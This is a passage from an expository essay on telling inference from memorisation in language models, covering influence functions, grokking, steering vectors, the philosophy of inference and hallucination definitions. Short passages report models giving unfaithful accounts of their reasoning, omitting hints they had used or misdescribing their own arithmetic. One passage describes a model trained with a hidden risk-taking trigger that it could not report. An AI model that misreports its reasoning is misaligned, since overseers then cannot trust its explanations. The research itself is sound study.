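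The same models can show how a training document affects a different text. For example, training on one version of a news agency report about Pope Benedict raised accuracy on a nearly identical report from another website by 12 points.

The second text could also be a question, in which case the size of the effect depends on how the evidence is spread across documents. Suppose that n documents each state a fact and a model needs only one of them to answer. When each model trains on a random quarter of the data, one document makes a difference only if the other n − 1 are all missing. Its effect is 0.75ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.75 for two documents and 0.08 for ten. If the answer follows only from two documents together, each has an effect of 0.25, because the other must also be present. In the hidden-city experiment, with thousands of distances per city, removing one document would probably have no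 measurable effect. The same would be true if the model had guessed from its prior, so researchers would have to remove large groups of distances to distinguish inference from guessing.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs no retraining. It compares how probable a passage's ending is after its own beginning with how probable that ending is, on average, after random beginnings. For example, "John Doe" may be a likely continuation of "The murder was committed by" because it is a common placeholder name. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual test counts as memorised appeared to be common in this way. On 50 passages, the new scores correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation.

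However, this test does not distinguish memorisation from inference, only from common phrases. A model that can add will give "61" a high probability after "25 + 36 =" and a low one after most other text. The test would count the answer as memorised even if the model had calculated it.

### Influence functions

Nobody can train hundreds of copies of a large model to study a few answers. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a document from a single trained model. They use gradients, which describe how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and the Hessian, H, a matrix that describes how the gradients themselves change. With N training documents, the estimated rise in the loss on an answer q after removing document x is:

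(1/N) × (gradient for q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient for x)

A positive value means that the document made the answer more likely.

For example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and three training examples, 2, 4 and 9. The loss on each example is half its squared distance from w, so the best w is the mean, 5. At that point the gradient for the 9 is 5 − 9 = −4, and the Hessian is 1. The formula estimates that removing the 9 would change w by −4/3, to 3.67. The actual new value is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The estimate improves with more examples because each one has less effect on w.

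The Hessian of a large language model has too many entries to compute. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which doesn't hold for large networks. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), practical influence functions can measure something other than the effect of retraining without a document. Roughly, they estimate how the trained model would respond if the document were given slightly more or less weight.

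### Documents behind facts and reasoning

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used EK-FAC to study whether models retrieve the answers to maths questions or work them out. It tested two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points. The models wrote out their steps on the reasoning questions.

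For each response, the researchers ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on it and searched the top 500 for the answer. With the smaller model, they found the answer for 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger model, which was asked more obscure factual questions, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

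The data did contain answers to some of the reasoning steps. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found answers to individual steps in documents outside the top 500. The top documents often showed a method instead. Formulas or code for calculating a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas the documents that helped with factual questions mostly differed from one question to the next. Control questions that looked like the maths questions but required no reasoning mostly lacked this overlap.

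Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models applied procedures learned from many documents. They acknowledge that the models might instead have retrieved answers from rare documents outside the sample, but consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored the influence of the finetuning data.

### How reliable are the rankings?

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. Ruis and colleagues had better results. When they removed influential documents from a finetuning set and retrained a model, its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of random documents.

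Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, retrained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 400 times and compared the results with the predictions of four methods. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a method perfectly predicted which changes to the data mattered most. EK-FAC scored 0.26, TrackStar, which compresses the gradients to save space, scored 0.18, and SOURCE, which uses several checkpoints from training, scored 0.39. MAGIC scored 0.98, but it has to work backwards through the entire training run, so it can't analyse a finished model whose developers kept no record of that run. *dattri-LLM* (2026) reports higher correlations for EK-FAC, between 0.40 and 0.66, in three other settings.

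The near-perfect score in *MAGIC* (2025) measures only how well the method predicts the effect of changing the training data on one specific model, trained without randomness. But Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) warn in *f-INE* that an example can appear critical in one training run and irrelevant in the next. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore propose in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* to predict how data changes the whole range of outputs over many runs.

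*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attribution methods on Qwen3.5-4B finetuned on invented facts, so the correct sources were known in advance. When one document taught each fact, EK-FAC, a gradient-based method, ranked that document first 70% of the time. When 50 documents taught each fact, only 45% of them appeared in its top 50. On invented rules for sorting objects by their properties, no gradient-based method found more than 32% of the sources.

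One cause is that the gradient for each token includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If a trained model predicts the crucial word with 99% probability, this factor is 0.01, so less informative words can dominate the document's score. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the share of correct sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

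This problem weakens part of the evidence from Ruis and colleagues. A trained model gives a probability of nearly 1 to 3 as the answer to 7 − 4, so a document stating this result could rank low even if the model had learned it there. The researchers divided each score by the size of the document's gradient, but other words in the same document can still outweigh the result. The high ranking of documents with slope formulas is therefore better evidence than the low ranking of documents with answers.

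Influence functions can also miss the sources of ordinary facts. In *Under the Influence*, at most 35% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for a fact mentioned both of its parts, such as Paris and France. When K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was used on models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one part.

The method works better for large groups of documents. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* to find sentences that teach a grammatical rule without showing the construction being tested. In one test, a model should choose "themselves" over "itself" after a subject that contains a relative clause, such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch". One influential sentence, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", has no relative clause.

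For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, the researchers removed the 60,000 most influential sentences of this indirect kind and retrained their models. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 points more than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The models had therefore learned partly from indirect evidence, and the researchers had found much of it by ranking sentences by influence. But they didn't check by hand whether their filters had missed any direct examples.

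### Grokking

Tracing an answer to its documents doesn't show what the model did with them. In some small networks, researchers have followed the computation itself.

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small transformers on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On division modulo 97, with half the table used for training, a network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of that half right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

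Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network added numbers modulo 113. It converted each number into an angle by multiplying it by a constant, w, chosen so that 113 steps make a whole number of turns. It then combined the angles using a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network's score for each possible answer c was roughly a sum of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), using a few values of w. Every term is largest when c is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113, so for 100 + 20 the highest score goes to 7. Unlike a table of memorised sums, this method works for pairs the network never saw.

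To find out when the network began to use it, the researchers removed these wave patterns from its output at different stages of training. Early on, the network still did well on its training examples without them, so it must have memorised those answers. Later, it did much worse without them even on the training examples, because it was now using a different circuit, meaning a group of components that perform a computation together.

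The new circuit started to form well before accuracy on unseen sums rose. Accuracy rose when weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, removed what remained of the memorised solution. The nuclear-norm account also relies on a preference for small weights, though it concerns a different task. In 2023, Vikrant Varma and colleagues showed that a network that had grokked went back to memorising when they continued training it on a much smaller set of examples. This suggests that a network can store a short list of answers with smaller weights than a general method needs.

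Boshi Wang and colleagues (2024) found grokking in transformers trained to combine two invented facts. Long after memorising the training data, the models learned to retrieve the first fact in their lower layers and the second in their upper layers. They could then form new pairs from facts they had already used in other combinations, but failed with facts they had never combined. The researchers attributed this failure to the fact that training never required the upper layers to store a second copy of those facts.

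This kind of analysis can show that a particular network gets its answers from a general method rather than a stored list, which testing the answers alone can't show. But the modular addition network is tiny, and its task has a mathematical solution that researchers can recognise. In a large model, a partial trace can't rule out recall elsewhere in the model.

### One steering vector

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* reports that finetuning a larger model can, in effect, add a steering vector, a single list of numbers that shifts the model's activations in one direction. The researchers finetuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on the hidden-city and function tasks and on choices between risky and safe options. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices. When they restricted these matrices to one layer,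 the activations changed along nearly the same line at every token they examined, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar.

They then trained steering vectors directly, without LoRA. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name appeared in the text. These vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the out-of-context questions. The researchers suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as Tokyo or caution, and that its existing circuits use those representations in many tasks. If so, finetuning only has to find a vector that activates the right concept.

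This leaves the model little to infer when it answers. The code name activates something like the concept of Tokyo, and the model recalls what people eat there. But the original model had no link between the code name and Tokyo. It learned the link during training by fitting distances from many documents, and the vector stores the result compactly, as the name "Tokyo" would. The mechanism therefore explains how the model stores and uses its conclusion, but training still had to get from the evidence to that conclusion.

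It explains away more of the result for risky choices. A vector that promotes risk in general would make the model more likely both to make risky choices and to use the word "risky". The model could therefore call itself risky after this finetuning without having noticed any pattern in its own behaviour.

The experiments show that one vector can be enough, but they don't show that every finetuned model uses one. Training with different random seeds produced vectors that were not very similar, so several different vectors can have the same effect. LoRA on all layers did very poorly on the out-of-context questions about cities and functions, so there was no success in those runs to explain. The researchers also trained models to take risks only when a trigger was present. A steering vector could produce this behaviour, but models trained with either a steering vector or LoRA could not report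 that they had a trigger.

If this account is right, inference should be harder when the original model doesn't already represent the conclusion. That would fit the weak results Hu and colleagues got with invented people. The account also suggests a problem with training on exclusions. A vector for Paris might make "Place 41827 is not Tokyo" and the denials for the other eight cities easier to predict. But a vector that made "not" more likely after the code name would also lower the loss, without encoding anything about Paris.

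### Asking the model

A model's own account of how it reached an answer is much easier to get, but it is weak evidence. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

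This is unsurprising for a model trained to predict the next word. Written explanations of addition usually describe carrying, so the model learns to produce that description. The training loss doesn't depend on whether the description matches the model's internal computation.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can be better evidence, because the model generates its answer with those steps as input. Researchers can change or shorten the steps to see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that how much the answer depended on the steps varied greatly from task to task.

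A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in the prompts for two reasoning models and looked at cases where the models had used them. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Likewise, a model could write "It isn't Tokyo or Lagos, so it must be Paris" when its prior already favoured Paris. Comparing the twin models described earlier would show whether the exclusions affected the answer, whatever reasons the model gave.

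## When does a reconstruction count as reasoning?

Suppose researchers finetune two copies of a model on documents about Place 41827, which stands for Paris. The documents rule out the other nine cities on a list of ten. One copy eliminates those nine and answers "Paris". The other ignores the denials and also answers "Paris", because that is its usual answer when asked to name a city. Both answers are true and supported by the evidence, but only the first copy used that evidence.

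Whether a model reasoned therefore depends on how its answer depends on the evidence, not on whether the answer is true. If a mistake in the documents had ruled out Paris and left Oslo, the first copy would have answered "Oslo" by the same steps. Philosophers disagree about what kind of dependence inference requires, even in people.

### True by luck

On a traditional analysis, someone knows a claim if it is true, they believe it and their belief is justified. A lucky guess isn't justified. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Gettier Problem and the Definition of Knowledge* (2014) gives the example of Max, who guesses for no good reason that his racquet is in the closet and happens to be right. The copy that ignored the denials is similar, except that it had good evidence and didn't use it.

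Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that a belief can meet all three conditions without being knowledge. In a case quoted in Futility Closet's *The Gettier Problem* (2011), Smith justifiably believes that Jones will get a job, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists deny that such beliefs are knowledge.

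A language model could also reason well and be right only by luck, as Smith was. Suppose a bug gives Place 41827 the denials meant for another code, and both codes happen to stand for Paris. A model that correctly eliminates nine cities will reach the right answer, but from evidence meant for the other code. Showing that a model reasoned is therefore easier than showing that it knows something.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

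Someone recalls that it rained last night, knows that rain makes the streets wet, and concludes that the streets are wet. In *What is inference?*, Paul Boghossian (2012) asks what makes this an inference rather than a series of thoughts. His argument has three premises:

- One thought following another is not enough.
- One thought causing another is not enough either. A depressive may think "I am having so much fun" and always be led to think about how much suffering there is in the world, without inferring the second thought from the first.
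- What the depressive lacks is that he doesn't take his having fun to support the claim about suffering.

Boghossian concludes that inferring requires the thinker to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion for that reason. He calls this the Taking Condition. The condition would explain why people can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from the axioms, but hardly anyone could see that without the proof.

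In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) adds that a thinker infers only if we can hold it responsible for reasoning well or badly. He excludes machines because we might blame a machine's designers or users but not the machine. If he is right, no test of a language model's answers could show that it had inferred anything in his sense. But he accepts that what people call inference in machines may be something weaker, a transition that depends on the content of representations.

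The main objection is a regress that goes back to Lewis Carroll. Suppose inferring Q from P requires a thinker to represent that P supports Q. To use that representation, the thinker must get from "P supports Q" and "P" to "Q", which looks like another inference. That inference would require another representation, and so on without end. A second regress arises if the thinker can be justified in believing that P supports Q only through an inference, because every justified inference would then need another one before it.

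By 2018, Boghossian thought he could answer both objections. He argued that we grasp basic support relations by intuition, so no earlier inference is necessary, and that a general rule can guide behaviour without a further inference, as when a tennis player intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. Declan Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the tennis player does make an inference, by combining his conditional intention with the belief that the ball is coming to his left, even though he has no time to think it through consciously.

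Smithies also argues that the condition is too demanding. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" seems to have inferred that her father is home, although she presumably has no concept of one claim supporting another. The condition also fails to separate inference from association. The depressive could mistakenly take the fact that he is having fun to support the claim about suffering, and this mistake could then cause him to believe the claim by mere association. In a comment on Boghossian's paper, Crispin Wright (2012) also concluded that the condition should be dropped.

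### A disposition that follows the evidence

An account of inference without the Taking Condition has to rely on how the premises cause the conclusion. *The normative force of reasoning* (Wedgwood, 2006) treats reasoning as a causal process in which considering the premises leads to accepting the conclusion.

Hilary Kornblith applies a similar idea to animals. As Boghossian describes it, Kornblith contrasts a frog, which will repeatedly snap at a rolling pellet as if it were a fly, with a bird, the piping plover. The plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for a particular animal once it has learned from experience that the animal is harmless. Kornblith counts this as reasoning because the plover combines new information with what it has stored.

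If a disposition of this kind is enough, researchers can show that a language model infers by finding that its answers reliably follow the evidence. But one belief can directly cause another without being a reason for it. Smithies quotes an example from John Turri in which a neural malfunction makes a man's belief that his lettuce has wilted cause him to believe that the Patriots will win twelve games.

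Requiring reliability doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who always moved straight from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem would never go from a truth to a falsehood, yet Boghossian thinks the step would be unjustified. A defender of dispositions could reply that one transition is too narrow a test, because someone who was merely lucky, unlike someone with real insight, might move just as readily to a false statement.

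Other philosophers require a rule in addition to the disposition. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum hold that in the basic kind of inference, a rule built into the mind acts on the form of thoughts. "The chair is black" and "the couch is brown" have the same form, so the same rule can apply to both. A mind could have such a rule and still often break it by mistake, or behave as if it had the rule without having it. Tests of a model's answers therefore can't settle whether it has such a rule, but studying its internals sometimes can, as with the small network that added numbers by combining angles.

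### A difference of degree

Cameron Buckner rejects a sharp line between inference and association. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) illustrate his view with lions that learned to hunt giraffes. A giraffe's kick is normally dangerous, but these lions learned that they could safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. They recognised new situations as similar to earlier ones and acted accordingly. Buckner holds that inference at its simplest is this kind of flexible judgement of similarity, which makes it a refined form of association.

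If so, the useful question is how far a language model's patterns extend and how well they adapt to the situation, not whether the model reasons *or* matches patterns. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) similarly proposes studying measurable properties of models' inferences under uncertainty instead of debating a vague notion of reasoning. *Language and Thought* (2025) credits large language models with general reasoning because they regularly draw reasonably good conclusions across a wide range of subjects.

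Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum instead treat association as a distinct kind of transition. Gottlieb and colleagues use this distinction to argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. Their first premise is that a transition is probably associative if it can be changed directly only by conditioning, not by giving reasons. For example, someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may still feel sick at its smell after learning that poison caused the vomiting. They also argue that language models' transitions can be changed directly only by conditioning.

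They defend the second premise by comparing training with two kinds of conditioning. A model that has learned to put "furiously" after "sleep" will stop if it is trained on enough text in which other words follow "sleep", just as a dog stops salivating at a bell that no longer comes with food. Low ratings for replies such as "that's a stupid question" make the model less likely to give such replies, much as a shock collar discourages a dog from leaving the yard.

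The experiments with implanted facts only partly fit this account. When challenged, finetuned models held on to false claims, but prompted models gave them up more readily, which looks more like responding to reasons. Gottlieb and colleagues deny that conversation changes a model by giving it reasons, though they call conversation the hardest case to classify.

Their test also groups together very different processes. Only further training could change the network that added numbers by combining angles, so the test would class its additions as associative, even though it used a general method that worked for unseen pairs. They could reply that the test applies only to mental states, which such a small network probably lacks. But being open to reasons and using a general method are different properties, and experiments on scattered evidence mostly test for a general method.

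### False content and unsupported content

Definitions of hallucination differ over whether a true statement can count as one. Early uses of the word described text that the model's input did not support. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), many researchers now use it for any fluent text that is factually wrong. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) refers to "plausible yet nonfactual content", and *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) refers to content inconsistent with reality.

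Other definitions depend on the evidence. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) has annotators label a description of an image as a hallucination if it is inaccurate or more specific than the image justifies. "This is a beach in Thailand" is a hallucination if the picture shows an ordinary tropical beach, and by this rule it would remain one even if the photographer took the picture in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background.

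*The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) instead counts a statement as a hallucination if the model gives it without qualification and a suitable expert judges it incoherent, incorrect or unverified. The table applies the three kinds of definition to a model's unqualified statement that Place 41827 is Paris, assuming that the expert knows which city the code stands for.

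| How the model reached "Paris" | Is it true? | False content | Unsupported content | Expert's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated nine cities | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guessed, with four cities left | Yes | No | Hallucination | No |
| Guessed, with four cities left | No | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Eliminated nine cities, but one denial was wrong | No | Hallucination | No | Hallucination |

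The definitions disagree about lucky guesses and about sound inferences from bad evidence. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) also does not count every error as a hallucination. It treats hallucination as a by-product of generalisation, which can be reasonable without being guaranteed correct. Huang and colleagues use a causal criterion, which draws the line in yet another place.

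Even the definition based on support fails to exclude the copy that ignored nine denials. The evidence supported "Paris", but the model didn't base its answer on it. To catch this case, researchers have to examine what the model did with the evidence.

False content is easier to measure than unsupported content, because researchers need only an answer key. To judge whether a claim is supported, they need to know what evidence the model had. They can rarely know this for pretraining, but they can control the evidence in a test. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), for instance, includes questions about a value that is missing from a supplied document, and assesses whether the response fits the information available.

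### Working standards

Researchers can test for inference without first settling what it is. Five standards, each supported by at least one of these accounts, would exclude most cases that only look like inference. The standards work only if no training document states the answer, because a model that recalled a stated fact could meet all five.

| Standard | Main motivation | What could pass without it |
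|---|---|---|
| The evidence is enough to support the answer | Inferences rest on good or bad reasons; hallucination is unsupported content | A lucky choice among four remaining cities |
| The answer changes when the evidence does | Inference as an evidence-sensitive disposition | An answer the model would have given anyway |
| The conclusion carries over to new kinds of question | Inference by general rules, or by flexible judgements of similarity | A phrase or shortcut tied to one form of question |
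| The answers beat the prior | Reliability | An effect too weak to correct the model's default answers |
| Confidence falls when the evidence is thin | Belief comes in degrees | A model that eliminates some options, then treats a guess as fact |

The answer has to change in the direction the evidence supports, and we can measure that direction for each item by comparing twin models. A model that assigns a claim a higher probability after training on a denial of that claim is sensitive to the evidence but infers the wrong conclusion from it.

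Boghossian's argument for general rules explains why it matters whether an inference carries over to new subjects. Someone who can infer that the streets are wet can also draw a conclusion of the same form about exotic kinds of space-time, while knowing almost nothing about them. The question about currency tests whether a language model can do the same. But failing such a test is weaker evidence against reasoning than passing it is for reasoning, because a model may have stored the facts it needs and still not use them. The models trained by Hu and colleagues often used people's stored birth years only after writing them out.

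The confidence standard fits *Justified inference* (Wedgwood, 2011), which bases its account of competent inference on degrees of belief. But this standard and the one about sufficient evidence measure how good the reasoning is more than whether there was any. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that a bad inference is still an inference. A model that is 97% sure of Paris with four cities left may have correctly eliminated the other six before jumping to a conclusion. Dropping the two standards would credit such a model with reasoning, perhaps accurately, but would also make its guesses look better founded than they are.

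None of the standards requires the model to explain why its evidence supports its answer, though such a requirement would come closest to Boghossian's Taking Condition. Boghossian argues that being ready to cite a reason isn't what makes it someone's reason, though it may be very good evidence that it is. A language model's explanation is weaker evidence, as Claude 3.5 Haiku showed when it described its own addition inaccurately. We therefore lose little in practice by omitting the requirement, but a model could meet every standard and still not infer in Boghossian's sense.

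### Fourteen correct answers out of twenty

Suppose a model has to identify 20 hidden items, each from a list of ten candidates, and gets 14 right. If each answer has a probability p of being right and the answers are independent, the chance of exactly k correct answers out of 20 is:

C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

Random guessing has a 0.1 chance of getting each question right, which gives two correct answers on average. The chance of guessing at least 14 of the 20 correctly is about 2 in 10 billion, which looks decisive.

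But random guessing is the wrong comparison if the model's prior favours some of the right answers. Suppose many of the hidden items are famous cities, and the model would get 30% right without the evidence. It would then average six correct answers, and its chance of getting 14 or more would be about 1 in 3,800. A score of 14 would still be strong evidence that the prior alone didn't produce the result, but a score at least that high is over a million times as likely as under random guessing. If the model kept the six correct answers its prior would have supplied, the evidence would account for only eight of the 14.

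The 30% also needs careful measurement. If it came from a single test with six correct answers out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be 50%. At that rate, the chance of 14 or more correct answers would be about 6%.

These calculations change if the answers depend on one another. Suppose the 20 items form ten pairs, and the model always gets both items in a pair right or both wrong. Fourteen correct answers then count as seven successes in ten attempts. With a 30% prior, the chance of at least seven is about 0.011, roughly 40 times the original figure.

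Luck can also affect a whole training run. Suppose that, without useful evidence, a model's default answers give it a 50% success rate on the hidden items in half of all runs and a 10% success rate in the other half. The average is still 30%, but the chance of getting 14 or more of the 20 items right is now about 0.029. Differences in item difficulty alone don't cause this problem. If ten items always had a 50% chance and the other ten a 10% chance, all independently, the probability would fall to about 0.00004.

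Repeating the whole experiment deals with both kinds of dependence. Researchers can finetune several copies of the model, each with new code names and assignments, as *Connecting the Dots* did with ten copies, and treat each run as one observation. If the evidence had no effect and each run were equally likely to score above or below its matched comparison, all ten would score above it with a probability of 1 in 1,024, no matter how strongly the answers within a run depend on one another.
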